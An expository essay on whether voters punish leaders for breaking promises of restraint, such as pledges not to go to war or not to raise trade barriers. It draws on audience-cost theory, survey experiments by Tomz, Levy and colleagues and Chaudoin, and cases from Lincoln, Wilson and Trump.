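# Whether publics punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint or for keeping them

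## How audience costs work, and why promises of restraint are different

An audience cost is the approval or support a leader loses at home for saying one thing in foreign policy and doing another. Political scientists have studied it mostly through threats, as when a president warns an invading country that American troops will push it back, but keeps the troops at home while the invasion goes on. A restraint pledge, by contrast, is a public promise by a leader or state not to take a certain action, such as using force or building a weapon. Abraham Lincoln made one in his first inaugural address in 1861, when he declared that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. He broke it that summer by sending Union forces to attack at Manassas Junction in Virginia.

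Voters could hold leaders to such pledges in two senses. They could think less of an action because the leader had promised not to take it, or they could like the leader less for breaking the pledge than they would have for keeping it. The first can be true without the second, since a voter may dislike the broken promise and still be glad of the action.

### Fearon's argument about threats

In a crisis between two states, each side has reason to exaggerate how willing it is to fight, so the other side has little reason to believe what it says. The political scientist James Fearon proposed that voters could make a leader's threats more believable by punishing the leader for backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or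 escalate. The punishment for backing down, called an audience cost, grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who backs down also loses whatever the two states are quarrelling over, no matter when the concession comes.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a leader would lose 10 units by fighting and 6 by conceding the disputed territory. The leader would rather concede, and an opponent who knows this will wait for the concession. Now suppose the leader publicly threatens war, and voters would punish backing down with a further loss of 5 units. Conceding would now mean losing 11 units, while fighting would still mean losing 10, so the leader would rather fight. An opponent who sees this has a reason to give way.

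Audience costs can also help an opponent judge whether a leader is willing to fight. A leader who has no intention of fighting will hesitate to make a public threat if the public would punish backing down, so an opponent can learn something from a leader who does make one. But if both leaders commit themselves before either has learned how determined the other is, they may end up in a war that neither wanted at the start.

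Fearon suggested that democracies should be better at this than dictatorships, because their leaders answer to voters. This became the most popular part of the theory, although Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that it is a working hypothesis added to the model and does not follow from it. Slantchev also stresses that the model assumes the punishment and works out only its consequences. Later theorists have suggested that voters might punish a bluff because it damages the country's credibility or reveals that the leader is bad at foreign policy, but whether voters do punish is an empirical question.

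### Why history alone cannot test it

One way to test whether publics punish bluffs is to collect cases in which leaders backed down and see whether they suffered for it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, mention one such statistical test, which found no extra punishment for democratic leaders. But leaders can foresee punishment, and they will avoid making the threats that would hurt them most. Suppose half of all leaders face voters who would take 40 points off their approval for a bluff, while the other half face voters who would take off 2. If leaders in the first half never bluff, a historian who averages over the bluffs that took place will report a loss of 2 points, when the true average across all leaders is 21.

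This is selection bias, because audience costs themselves affect which cases are available to study. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that this problem has led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. They try to estimate a separate audience cost for each country using a statistical model of how states start and settle disputes, so their estimates can only be as good as that model.

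The same selection effect applies to promises of restraint. A leader who suspects that war is coming, and that voters would resent a broken promise, has good reason not to make one. So most of the broken promises on record probably come from leaders who expected to escape punishment or were surprised by events. If those leaders stayed in office, we would learn little about how voters would have treated the leaders who chose not to promise.

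Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the problem by using a survey experiment, which took the choice away from leaders. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a story, so that they can trace differences in the answers to the difference in the story. Tomz's respondents read about a country that had sent its army into a neighbouring one. In one version, the American president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push out the invaders and then did nothing. The United States sends no troops in either version, and only the president's words differ. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive and power, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis.

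Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The gap widened when the president had escalated further before backing down. It appeared throughout the population and was largest among politically active citizens. When Tomz asked for reasons, 72 percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) cite this figure in *Backing Out or Backing In?* as evidence that consistency is what matters. The figure falls to 61 percent when respondents who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation are excluded.

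The 16-point gap is between a president who bluffed and one who promised to stay out and kept the promise. It therefore includes any credit voters gave for keeping a pledge of restraint, along with the penalty for the bluff and any belligerence cost (approval lost for threatening force in the first place). Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz showed audience costs exist without comparing them with the political damage of going to war. A president who loses 16 points by backing down may still be right to back down if the war would lose 25.

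### What changes when the promise is to hold back

Levy and colleagues argue that if voters punish a bluff because they value consistency, they should also punish a broken promise of restraint. They use "backing out" for threatening to act and then not acting, and "backing in" for promising not to act and then acting. Earlier experiments treated "the president stays out" as a final outcome, but a real president who has promised to stay out has to keep deciding whether to do so.

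But the two failures differ in what the leader does, which matters a great deal to voters. A leader who fails to carry out a threat does less than promised, while one who breaks a pledge of restraint does more, and many voters may have wanted that extra action all along. Three quantities, all measured in points of approval, separate the effect of breaking the promise from the effect of the action itself.

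- The policy preference, D, is how much more voters approve of acting than of refraining when the leader made no promise. It is negative if they prefer restraint.
- The promise penalty, P, is how much less they approve of the action because the leader had promised not to take it.
- The reward for keeping, K, is how much more they approve of refraining because the leader had promised to refrain.

Write A for approval. The definitions are then:

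D = A(act, no promise) − A(refrain, no promise)

P = A(act, no promise) − A(act after promise)

K = A(refrain after promise) − A(refrain, no promise)

A leader who has already made the pledge faces a choice between acting after the promise and refraining after it. By the definition of P, approval for acting is A(act, no promise) − P. By the definition of K, approval for refraining is A(refrain, no promise) + K. Subtract the second from the first, and the two "no promise" terms combine into D:

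A(act after promise) − A(refrain after promise) = D − P − K

This is the net gain from breaking the pledge. If the gain is positive, breaking the pledge makes the leader more popular. Public opinion gives the leader a reason to keep the pledge only if P + K exceeds D.

The table applies this to three publics, using invented numbers. In each, P is 12 and K is 0, so voters take off 12 points for a broken promise and add none for a kept one.

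| Public | Refrain, no promise | Act, no promise | D | Refrain after promise | Act after promise | Net gain from breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | 40 | 60 | +20 | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Mildly hawkish | 45 | 52 | +7 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| Dovish | 55 | 40 | −15 | 55 | 28 | −27 |

All three publics dislike the broken promise equally, but the leader of the hawkish public gains 8 points overall by breaking it, while the leader of the dovish public loses 27. A researcher who measured only P would find a sizable audience cost in every row and might conclude that restraint pledges bind leaders, even though this pledge does not bind the leader in the top row.

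The dovish row makes the pledge look more effective than it is, for a different reason. A leader with a dovish public would have lost 15 points by acting even without a promise, so the pledge reinforces a decision that opinion already favoured. The promise changes which choice is more popular only among the mildly hawkish. In general, a pledge has this effect when D lies between zero and P + K, that is, when voters would somewhat prefer action but care enough about the leader's word to forgo it. With these numbers, that range is 12 points wide.

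D can also change after the leader has spoken, and what matters is its value when the leader is tempted to break the promise. Lincoln made his promise before the bombardment of Fort Sumter and broke it afterwards. An attack, or a rival's new weapon, may turn a public that favoured restraint into one that wants action. A pledge that was popular and safe when it was made then stops holding the leader back, even though voters dislike broken promises as much as before.

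A leader who breaks a threat, by contrast, refrains from acting, so a public that wants action punishes both the inaction and the broken word. With the same 12-point penalty and no reward for a kept threat, breaking a threat leaves the leader 32 points worse off with the hawkish public and 3 points better off with the dovish one. The voters who make a leader's threats believable may therefore be the wrong ones to enforce a promise of restraint. This is the main reason findings about threats do not simply carry over to such promises.

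### The objection that voters care about policy

Snyder and Borghard doubt that the penalty for inconsistency matters much in real politics. They reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and studied closely the cases that should have been easiest for Fearon's theory, those with a clear ultimatum or an aroused public. They looked for a public that had opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. They found no clear case. At Suez in 1956, democratic leaders backed down and escaped punishment. Where audience costs did appear, they were secondary and came from publics that had been hawkish before any threat was made.

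Leaders also leave themselves ways out of their threats. They warn of grave consequences without naming them, or say afterwards that the opponent's action was not quite the kind they had meant. A promise of restraint can have similar loopholes. In a letter of April 1861, Lincoln repeated that he had no purpose to invade Virginia, but added "as I understand the word invasion".

Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) also found little historical evidence of Fearon's mechanism. It examined great-power crises from 1875 to 1962 that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, including Fashoda, the two Moroccan crises, Berlin and Cuba. Trachtenberg reasoned that the mechanism works only if the opponent understands that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down for fear of the voters. But leaders mostly preferred to keep their freedom of action, and their opponents seldom noticed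 the domestic constraints on them.

Slantchev replies that these two observations are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid clear public threats because such threats would limit their options, they must believe that audience costs are real. He also finds cases in Trachtenberg's material that support the theory. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it had to accept a settlement that looked humiliating.

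The Fashoda crisis of 1898, a confrontation between Britain and France on the upper Nile, shows how hard it is to identify audience costs in the historical record. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence, after which even small concessions became impossible. Slantchev counts this as a public constraining its leader. Snyder and Borghard observe that the British public was furious with France before Salisbury published anything, which makes the audience cost redundant. Both accounts fit the events because D was already so high that P can't be observed.

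Audience costs are also hard to find in archives because, as Gartzke and Lupu (2012) note in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, a leader who planned to use the public in this way would have good reason not to write it down. A lack of documents therefore proves little. Gartzke and Lupu also question the theory itself, which assumes that voters know what their leaders have said in a crisis, though often voters may not.

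Snyder and Borghard are probably right that policy usually outweighs consistency, but D can be large compared with P while P is still above zero. In the example above, a dovish public takes 12 points off for a bluff, and the bluffer still ends up 3 points better off. The failure to find a dovish public punishing an empty threat is therefore what one would expect if voters cared somewhat about consistency and more about staying out of war. Snyder and Borghard also considered only threats and took no position on promises. The equivalent test for a promise of restraint would be whether a hawkish public punishes its leader for breaking the promise, even though it wanted the action the leader took.

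Theory gives some support to a middle position. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, argue that citizens should base punishments on the policy outcomes they want, but that these punishments need not match their opinions of the leader's actions. On this view, a voter who wants peace might have reason to punish a leader for an act the voter approved of at the time.

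### How to read a survey experiment

These studies randomly assign respondents to read about either a broken promise or a kept one. With enough respondents, the two groups will be similar in age, party and taste for war, so any sizeable difference in their reactions is probably caused by the story they read. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be hawks or doves, however, so when a study finds that hawks and doves react differently, the cause may be some other difference between them.

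The groups a study compares determine which question it can answer. To learn P, a researcher compares a leader who acts after promising not to with one who acts having promised nothing. To learn the net gain from breaking the promise, the researcher compares a leader who broke it with one who kept it. Separating D, P and K requires all four combinations of promising or saying nothing, and acting or not acting. Tomz's comparison group shows how easily a study can leave out the leader who says nothing.

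Chance also affects the measured differences in approval. For two groups of n people each, with approval near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). Levy and colleagues had roughly 370 people in each group, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95 percent margin of about 7 points either way. Chance could plausibly produce a 5-point gap between groups of that size, but is very unlikely to produce a 16-point gap. Estimating P + K uses all four groups, which widens the margin to about 10 points. A study can therefore provide fairly strong evidence that a leader loses approval by breaking a pledge, while leaving it quite uncertain how much of the loss is due to the promise.

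A harder doubt is whether the surveys are realistic. Respondents read that the president promised something and, a few lines later, that the president did the opposite. Snyder and Borghard suspect that this makes the inconsistency far more prominent than news coverage would. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), adds that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so a drop in approval may not reflect concern about the country's reputation abroad. That matters less for a pledge of restraint, since a general dislike of broken promises would still hurt the leader. The prominence of the inconsistency matters more, because in a real crisis the leader would be explaining why things had changed, and the original promise might be years old. The penalties in these surveys are best taken as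 what voters would impose if someone reminded them of the promise.

Surveys also measure approval rather than votes. Respondents judge one decision by a president who often has no name or party. In an election, perhaps three years later, they weigh that decision against the economy and their party loyalty. A 12-point loss of approval could turn into a much smaller loss of votes, or none if the people who disapprove were never going to support the leader. Lower approval can still hurt a leader before any election by making other policies harder to pass. But a leader in a final term or with a safe majority may be able to absorb a penalty that would frighten one who soon faces a close election.

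## A president who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it

In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues tested what happens to a president who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. They recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people to do small tasks online. Each respondent read about a foreign country that had invaded its neighbour. In half of the versions, the president said the United States would stay out of the conflict. In the rest, the president said American forces would help push out the invader if the attack continued. The attack always continued, and the president then either sent troops or kept them at home.

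Two of the six groups also read that the president changed course because of new information about whether involvement was in American interests, and that military experts agreed with the new decision. The researchers avoided phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm", which might have hinted at the right answer. They also ended the story at the decision, so respondents never learned whether a war went well or how many soldiers died.

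| What the president said | What the president did | Reason for the change | Respondents | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | – | 369 | 51% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | None given | 372 | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | New information | 370 | 51% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | – | 365 | 53% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | None given | 372 | 29% |
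| Will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | New information | 378 | 65% |

The last column counts people who approved strongly or somewhat. Respondents could also say they neither approved nor disapproved, so 41 percent approval does not mean that the other 59 percent disapproved.

### What breaking the promise cost

To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action. When the president sent troops, 53 percent approved if he had threatened to do so and 41 percent if he had promised not to, a penalty of 12 points (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 19). When the president stayed out, 51 percent approved if he had promised to do so and 29 percent if he had threatened to send troops, a penalty of 22 points. They concluded that voters punish inconsistency in both directions, but punish a broken promise of restraint less than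 an empty threat. The evidence that the two penalties differ is weaker than the evidence that each exists, because the 10-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 10 points.

When the president had promised to stay out, 51 percent approved of keeping the promise and 41 percent approved of breaking it. Levy and colleagues do not dwell on this comparison, but it shows that breaking the promise lowered approval by 10 points, with a margin of about 7 either way. Public opinion therefore gave the president a reason to keep the promise.

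The two comparisons give similar answers here (12 points and 10) only because respondents approved of going in and staying out almost equally. When the president acted consistently, 53 percent approved of going in and 51 percent approved of staying out. If sending troops had been 15 points more popular in every version, the penalty for inconsistency would still have been 12 points, but the president who broke the promise to stay out would have been 5 points more popular than the one who kept it.

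It therefore matters who took the survey. About 86 percent of the respondents were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults, and 47 percent had a college degree, compared with 30 percent. Levy and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups such as men, women and graduates and found penalties of similar size, although some were no longer statistically significant in the smaller samples. This supports the 12-point figure more than the 10-point figure, which depends on how much people want the war in the first place. An older sample might have wanted it more or less. Unlike Tomz, Levy and colleagues also gave every respondent the same crisis details to get more precise estimates, so their results describe a single, rather abstract invasion.

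### The missing president who said nothing

The 12-point difference comes from a comparison with a president who had threatened war, and that threat may also have changed approval. No group in this experiment read about a president who sent troops without saying anything beforehand.

The threat could have raised or lowered the president's approval. Some respondents may have given the president credit for carrying it out, so a silent president who sent troops would have scored below 53 percent. Others may dislike any president who threatens force, which would have put the silent president above 53 percent. The true penalty for breaking the promise would be 7 points if the silent president had 48 percent approval, and 17 points if the figure were 58 percent. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a silent president might get a different response from one who promises to stay out, and they suggest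 testing this in later work.

The post on Duck of Minerva argues that the usual comparison in experiments on threats, between a leader who backs down and one who stays out, is also biased, in this case towards finding audience costs. It describes an experiment in which American respondents punished both their own president and foreign leaders for backing down, but the measured cost was smaller for foreign leaders. Almost all of that difference arose because respondents approved less of the comparison group, foreign leaders who stayed out, rather than because they were more tolerant of foreign leaders who bluffed.

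Like Tomz's study, Levy and colleagues' experiment doesn't include a president who stays out without first saying what he will do, so neither can show how much of the approval for staying out was a reward for keeping the promise.

None of this affects the 10-point loss from breaking the promise, since both presidents in that comparison had made the same promise. It does affect how much of the loss we can attribute to the promise. The promise probably accounts for part of it, though the experiment doesn't show how much. If the promise made no difference and respondents simply preferred peace by 10 points, then only 41 percent would have approved of a silent president who went to war, and a prior threat must have raised that figure to 53 percent. A threat is unlikely to make a war that much more popular, especially if some voters dislike threats.

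The design may also bias the results because respondents rated the president's opening statement before they rated the handling of the whole crisis. Someone who has just approved of a promise to stay out may feel pressure to disapprove when the president breaks it. Levy and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up survey without the earlier question, and the results were much the same.

### When the president cites new information

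When the president cited new information, approval for entering the war after promising not to rose from 41 to 51 percent. Approval was also 51 percent for a president who stayed out as promised, and it was within 2 points of that for one who carried out a threat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these figures, a president who can cite new information loses little or no approval by breaking the promise.

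Respondents learned that involvement was in American interests and that military experts favoured it, which are both reasons to support the war itself. Approval may therefore have risen because the war looked like a better idea, and respondents may have minded the broken promise as much as before. To test whether the information excused the broken promise, the experiment would have needed a president who carried out a threat after receiving the same information. If approval for that president had also risen by 10 points, the information would not have excused the inconsistency.

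The experiment also did not include a president who learned that the war was in American interests and stayed out anyway. Some people who approved of staying out would presumably have objected if the experts had been calling for intervention. Such a president would probably be more popular for breaking the promise than for keeping it, so the tie at 51 percent understates the temptation to break it.

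In another follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues gave some respondents only the new intelligence, some only the experts' agreement, and some both. All three versions reduced the penalty for inconsistency, and new intelligence had a slightly larger effect than expert agreement. This matters because the government controls its own intelligence, so a president can announce that it has changed and voters will usually have no way to check.

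New information raised approval even more for a president who had made a threat and then dropped it, from 29 to 65 percent, which is 14 points higher than approval for staying out from the start. Levy and colleagues took the wording from a 2012 experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, in which 39 percent approved of a president who made a threat and then dropped it after receiving new information, compared with 33 percent for one who never got involved. That difference was in the same direction but smaller, and it was not statistically significant. Both experiments suggest that new information can remove the punishment for a bluff, but the evidence that voters reward the president for changing course comes mainly from the later one.

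So the same kind of explanation helped a president who dropped a threat by 36 points and one who broke a promise of restraint by 10 points. Levy and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why the public punishes backing in less than backing out. People who hear that a president has gone to war after promising not to may already assume that something has changed, so an explanation makes less difference to them. To check this, the researchers asked respondents who had read no explanation whether they thought the president had received new information. Those who read about the broken promise were 8 percentage points more likely to think so than those who read about the dropped threat.

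This probably explains only part of the difference. If an additional 8 percent of people assume that there was new information, and the assumption raises their approval by the full 36 points, overall approval rises by about 3 points, but the two penalties differ by 10. The estimate is rough, since some people in the groups that read about new information would have assumed it anyway, so the effect of believing it may be larger than 36 points.

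Levy and colleagues also suggest that respondents hear "not at this time" in a promise to stay out. In their story, the president who made a threat said troops would go if the attack continued. When it continued and no troops went, the president had clearly broken that commitment. The promise to stay out had no such condition, so a respondent could take it as a statement of current policy that the later intervention hardly contradicted. If Levy and colleagues are right, a president who ruled out war in all circumstances would lose more than 12 points by entering one, but this experiment did not vary how firmly the president spoke.

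The fictional president was also speaking to Americans at least as much as to the invader. Voters may do less to enforce a promise that mainly reassures a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries as it develops advanced AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the country. The new-information result gives some support to the last point. After respondents read that involvement was in American interests, a president who broke the promise was no longer less popular than one who kept it.

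### What respondents held against the president

After asking about approval, Levy and colleagues asked whether the president was competent, whether the president had hurt the reputation of the United States, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. When the president had dropped a threat, the share of respondents who called the president incompetent was more than 30 points higher than when the president had stayed out all along. The damage to reputation and credibility was similar in size.

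When a president promised to stay out of a war and then entered it, the share of respondents calling the president incompetent was only 8 points higher than when a president threatened war and carried out the threat. There was also little sign of harm to the country's reputation. But the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after a bluff. Levy and colleagues suggest that reputation suffered less than credibility because many people take "reputation" to mean a reputation for toughness, which a president does not lose by sending in the army.

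Levy and colleagues conclude that worries about credibility are an important reason why voters punish inconsistency. But respondents saw roughly the same damage to credibility in both cases, and the penalty was 22 points for the bluff and only 12 for the broken promise. If credibility alone explained the penalties, they should have been about equal. Competence fits the pattern better, since respondents were far more likely to call the president incompetent after a bluff. A president who threatens war and then does nothing may look weak or confused, while one who promises peace and then fights may seem to be reacting to events. Levy and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, partly because the questions overlap.

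Many respondents, then, thought that breaking a promise of restraint would make other countries trust the United States less, but approved of the decision anyway. New information restored almost all of the lost approval but only modestly restored credibility. A president who breaks such a promise with a good explanation may therefore satisfy voters at home while leaving foreign governments with doubts about the next promise. If foreign governments expect voters to accept the explanation, the president's fear of voters will do little to make the original promise believable.

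In a later round of the survey, the researchers asked whether the president had handled the situation in a morally right way. Respondents rated the president lower for both kinds of inconsistency, but the drop was again smaller when the president had promised to stay out and then went in.

### A replication that found no penalty

Seven years later, in July and August 2021, Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that a president who dropped a threat still lost support, but that a president who entered a war after promising to stay out did no worse than one who had behaved consistently. Takei and Paolino suggest that consistency may matter less than the literature on audience costs has assumed, or that voters may punish this kind of inconsistency only at certain times or in certain contexts.

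Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. A study with about 370 people in each group would detect a true penalty of 12 points about nine times in ten, but a true penalty of 6 points less than four times in ten. First published estimates also tend to be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish large effects. If the true penalty is around half the original estimate, neither study's result is surprising.

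Another possibility is that respondents paid less attention during the pandemic. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021) reported 33 replications of 12 earlier experiments, run on American samples between March and July 2020. The effects were mostly in the same direction as before but somewhat smaller, and there were signs that more people were answering without reading carefully. If a third of respondents in 2021 ignored the story, a 22-point penalty would shrink to about 15 points and still be easy to detect, while a 12-point penalty would shrink to 8, which a study with groups of 370 would miss about four times in ten. Takei and Paolino found this pattern, although they ran their survey a year after those replications, when attention may have recovered.

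A change in the national mood is not a very convincing explanation. The survey overlapped with the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, and respondents may have felt differently about foreign wars than people did in 2014. But the penalty for breaking the promise is the difference in approval between two presidents who both sent troops. If the public had become more or less keen on war, approval of both should have moved together, leaving the difference unchanged. A change of mood would matter more for the president's choice between war and peace.

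It could still affect the measured penalty by changing approval in the comparison group. If people in 2021 had come to dislike presidents who threaten war, approval of a president who carried out a threat would have fallen. The gap in approval between that president and the one who broke a promise would have narrowed or closed, even if voters minded the broken promise as much as before. A group whose president said nothing beforehand would have settled the question in both studies.

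Another experiment with a similar design, published by Quek in 2017, found that respondents did punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace. With two experiments finding a penalty and one finding none, the penalty probably exists but is smaller than 12 points. Averaging the original result with a second estimate of zero from groups of the same size would give 6 points, with a margin of about 5. A penalty of that size would make war the less popular choice only if the public was already almost evenly divided.

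### Wilson in 1917 and Trump in 2025

Presidents have broken real promises of peace, but the evidence on how voters reacted is much harder to interpret. Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1916 on having kept the United States out of the First World War despite several provocations by the German navy. By March 1917, after Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, he had decided on war. There were no scientific opinion polls at the time, and Wilson never stood for president again. His party lost both houses of Congress in 1918, but by then voters were judging the conduct of the war and everything else that had happened since. Wilson also had a strong new-information defence, because the submarine campaign was public knowledge. Some voters may not have thought he had broken his word at all, since boasting of having stayed out of a war is a looser commitment than promising to stay out in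 future.

Donald Trump's case is closer to the experiment. He returned to office after promising to avoid new wars, and American strikes on Iran began in June 2025. There were plenty of polls this time, but a poll on whether people approve of a strike cannot show how much support he lost by breaking his promise, because the answers combine what people think of the strike with what they think of the inconsistency.

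Splitting the results by party does not solve this. Suppose that, without the promise, 85 percent of the president's party and 15 percent of the opposing party would have approved of the strike, and that breaking the promise lowers approval by 10 points in each party. A poll taken afterwards would show approval of 75 percent and 5 percent. Both parties would have reacted to the broken promise in the same way, but someone reading the poll could easily conclude that the president's supporters did not care about it and that the opposition was angry about it. The same results could also come from a public that did not care about the promise and was slightly less keen on the strike to begin with.

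Comparing the president's general approval before and after the strikes is also unreliable, because the country may rally round a president at the start of a military operation and other news that week will move the figures too. Asking people directly whether the president broke a promise does not help much either. Supporters of the strikes can say that a short bombing campaign is not a war, much as Lincoln left himself room over the meaning of "invasion", while people who dislike the president have a strong incentive to say that it is.

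A pollster could separate the two reactions by reminding a random half of respondents about the promise before asking what they think of the strikes. If approval were lower in that half, the promise would be the cause. The comparison would understate the effect, though, because some people in the other half would remember the promise unprompted and already approve less because of it.

The closest experimental evidence on how party affects the penalty for Trump is Evers, Fisher and Schaaf's *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019). They ran their experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, when many people doubted that the usual rules of politics applied to Trump. Respondents read about either Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president making a threat and then backing down. Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. Trump and Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying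 that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump, although they doubted his credibility.

This is good reason not to assume that partisans will forgive their own president for anything. But Evers and colleagues studied dropped threats, and the results may not carry over to broken promises of peace. Dropping a threat gives supporters no new policy to rally behind, whereas a president who launches a strike will spend the following weeks defending it. Supporters who come to believe that the strike was right may dislike the inconsistency as much as the other party does and still approve of the president more than they would have if the promise had held. Even if both parties penalized the inconsistency equally, the president would then gain among supporters by breaking the promise and lose among opponents, many of whom would never have voted for the president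 anyway.

The experiment also took place before Trump had made any decisions as president. The following spring, he ordered airstrikes on Syria after years of tweeting against them. Croco and McDonald, whose article Evers and colleagues cite, reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that Trump's supporters, whose disapproval would have hurt him most, did not care about the change. The tweets were opinions from before he took office, so reversing them was milder than breaking a promise. But Trump still did more than his earlier statements had suggested, as a president does when breaking a promise of restraint.

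## Trade agreements: whether a promise outweighs what voters already want

A free trade agreement is a promise of restraint in economic policy, since each government agrees not to protect its industries from the other's exports. Such promises are in one respect easier to study than promises of peace, because many people have an opinion about protecting home industries before any dispute begins. A researcher can ask for that opinion and then see whether a broken agreement bothers people who wanted the protection.

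*Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2014) tested this with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in May and June 2012. The group-by-group figures come from the paper's 2012 draft. The published abstract describes the same pattern, and *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (Chilton and Linos 2021), a review of experiments on international law and public opinion, puts the published overall effect at 10 or 11 points, in line with the draft.

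### An import barrier that breaks an agreement

Respondents read about Arena Inc., an invented American maker of metal brackets that was losing customers to a cheaper European firm. All read that Arena would have to lay off workers if the imports continued. About a quarter also read that restricting imports would violate free trade agreements with Europe, and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears disputes over trade rules. Another quarter read that more expensive brackets would lead to job losses in construction. A third quarter read only that restrictions would have unspecified "adverse consequences", and the rest read no argument against them. In every version, the president imposed the restrictions.

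Among people who read no argument against the barrier, 68.8 percent approved of the president's decision. Approval was 58.0 percent among those who read about the agreements, a drop of 10.8 points with a margin of error of about 6. Reading about job losses in construction made almost no difference (67.5 percent approved). Approval was 64.5 percent among those who read the vague argument. That drop could be chance, but it suggests that some people think less of a president's decision after reading any objection. Approval was 6.5 points lower among those who read about the agreements than among those who read the vague argument, again with a margin of error of about 6.

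The agreement rules out imposing the barrier, so these figures estimate P, the promise penalty. They may be too low, because some respondents in the comparison group, who read nothing about agreements, presumably knew that the United States has promised not to raise trade barriers at will. In addition, a third of those who did read about the agreement could not pick that argument out of a list at the end of the survey. The figures may also be too high, because the threatened lawsuit gives even people who don't care about promises a reason to oppose the barrier. The promise was also the country's, and nothing in the story indicates that this president had made it.

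### Respondents who already had a view

Later in the survey, after unrelated questions on politics and world affairs, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. Respondents could choose "a lot" or "a little" in either direction, or neither. Chaudoin classed those who chose neither as having no opinion.

| View of trade | Respondents | Approve, no argument against | Approve, agreement mentioned | Change | Margin |
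|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours free trade | 380 | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 | ±10 |
| No opinion | 162 | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 | ±15 |
| Protectionist | 116 | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 | ±10 |

Chaudoin concludes that only people without an opinion on trade react to the broken agreement. Free traders already had a reason to dislike the trade barrier, and protectionists liked it too much to oppose it for the sake of consistency.

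This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. The drop among people with no opinion just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop among people with an opinion, taken together, was about 6 points, with a margin of error of 7, so their true penalty could be anywhere from zero to 13. The gap between the two groups is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 16. Chaudoin also compares the smaller drops with the 10.8 points for the whole sample, but only about six in ten respondents were asked the trade question, and their overall drop was closer to 8.

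The protectionists' muted reaction may partly reflect how Chaudoin measured approval. When 95 percent of a group approves, the figure has little room to move, and a shift from strong approval to mild approval doesn't change it. The number of protectionists who disapproved rose from 3 of 62 to 6 of 54, which could be a real increase or chance. Many of the free traders can't have held their view very firmly, since more than half approved of an import barrier after reading only the argument for it. Chaudoin's category for them combined people who would encourage trade "a little" with those who would encourage it "a lot".

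Respondents answered the trade question after reading the story, which could have influenced their answers, but Chaudoin found that their views on trade did not depend on which argument they had read. In a follow-up survey that July, Chaudoin tried to create protectionist feeling beforehand by asking half the respondents about unemployment and cheap foreign labour. Mentioning the agreement lowered approval of the barrier from 70.2 to 60.3 percent among respondents who were not asked these questions, but only from 65.8 to 63.4 percent among those who were. This pattern fits the theory, but each group had fewer than 125 people, again too few to show that the two drops differ. The leading questions also may not have worked as intended. They should have made the barrier more popular, but when the agreement was not mentioned, approval was 4 points lower among respondents who were asked them.

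### What this means for a leader with committed supporters

The evidence that voters care more about the policy than the promise is stronger than the evidence that only the undecided care about the promise. When the agreement was not mentioned, the trade barrier was 38 points more popular among protectionists than among free traders. Mentioning the agreement changed approval by 11 points in the whole sample and by 14 in the group that reacted most.

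The president in Chaudoin's experiment always imposed the barrier, so the experiment measures neither D nor the net gain from breaking the agreement. Among protectionists, however, 88.9 percent approved of the barrier even after reading about the agreement. Keeping the agreement would have been more popular with them only if an even larger share had approved of a president who let the layoffs go ahead, which seems unlikely. A president who relies on protectionist voters therefore probably has little to fear from them for breaking the agreement, whether their true penalty is 0 or 13 points.

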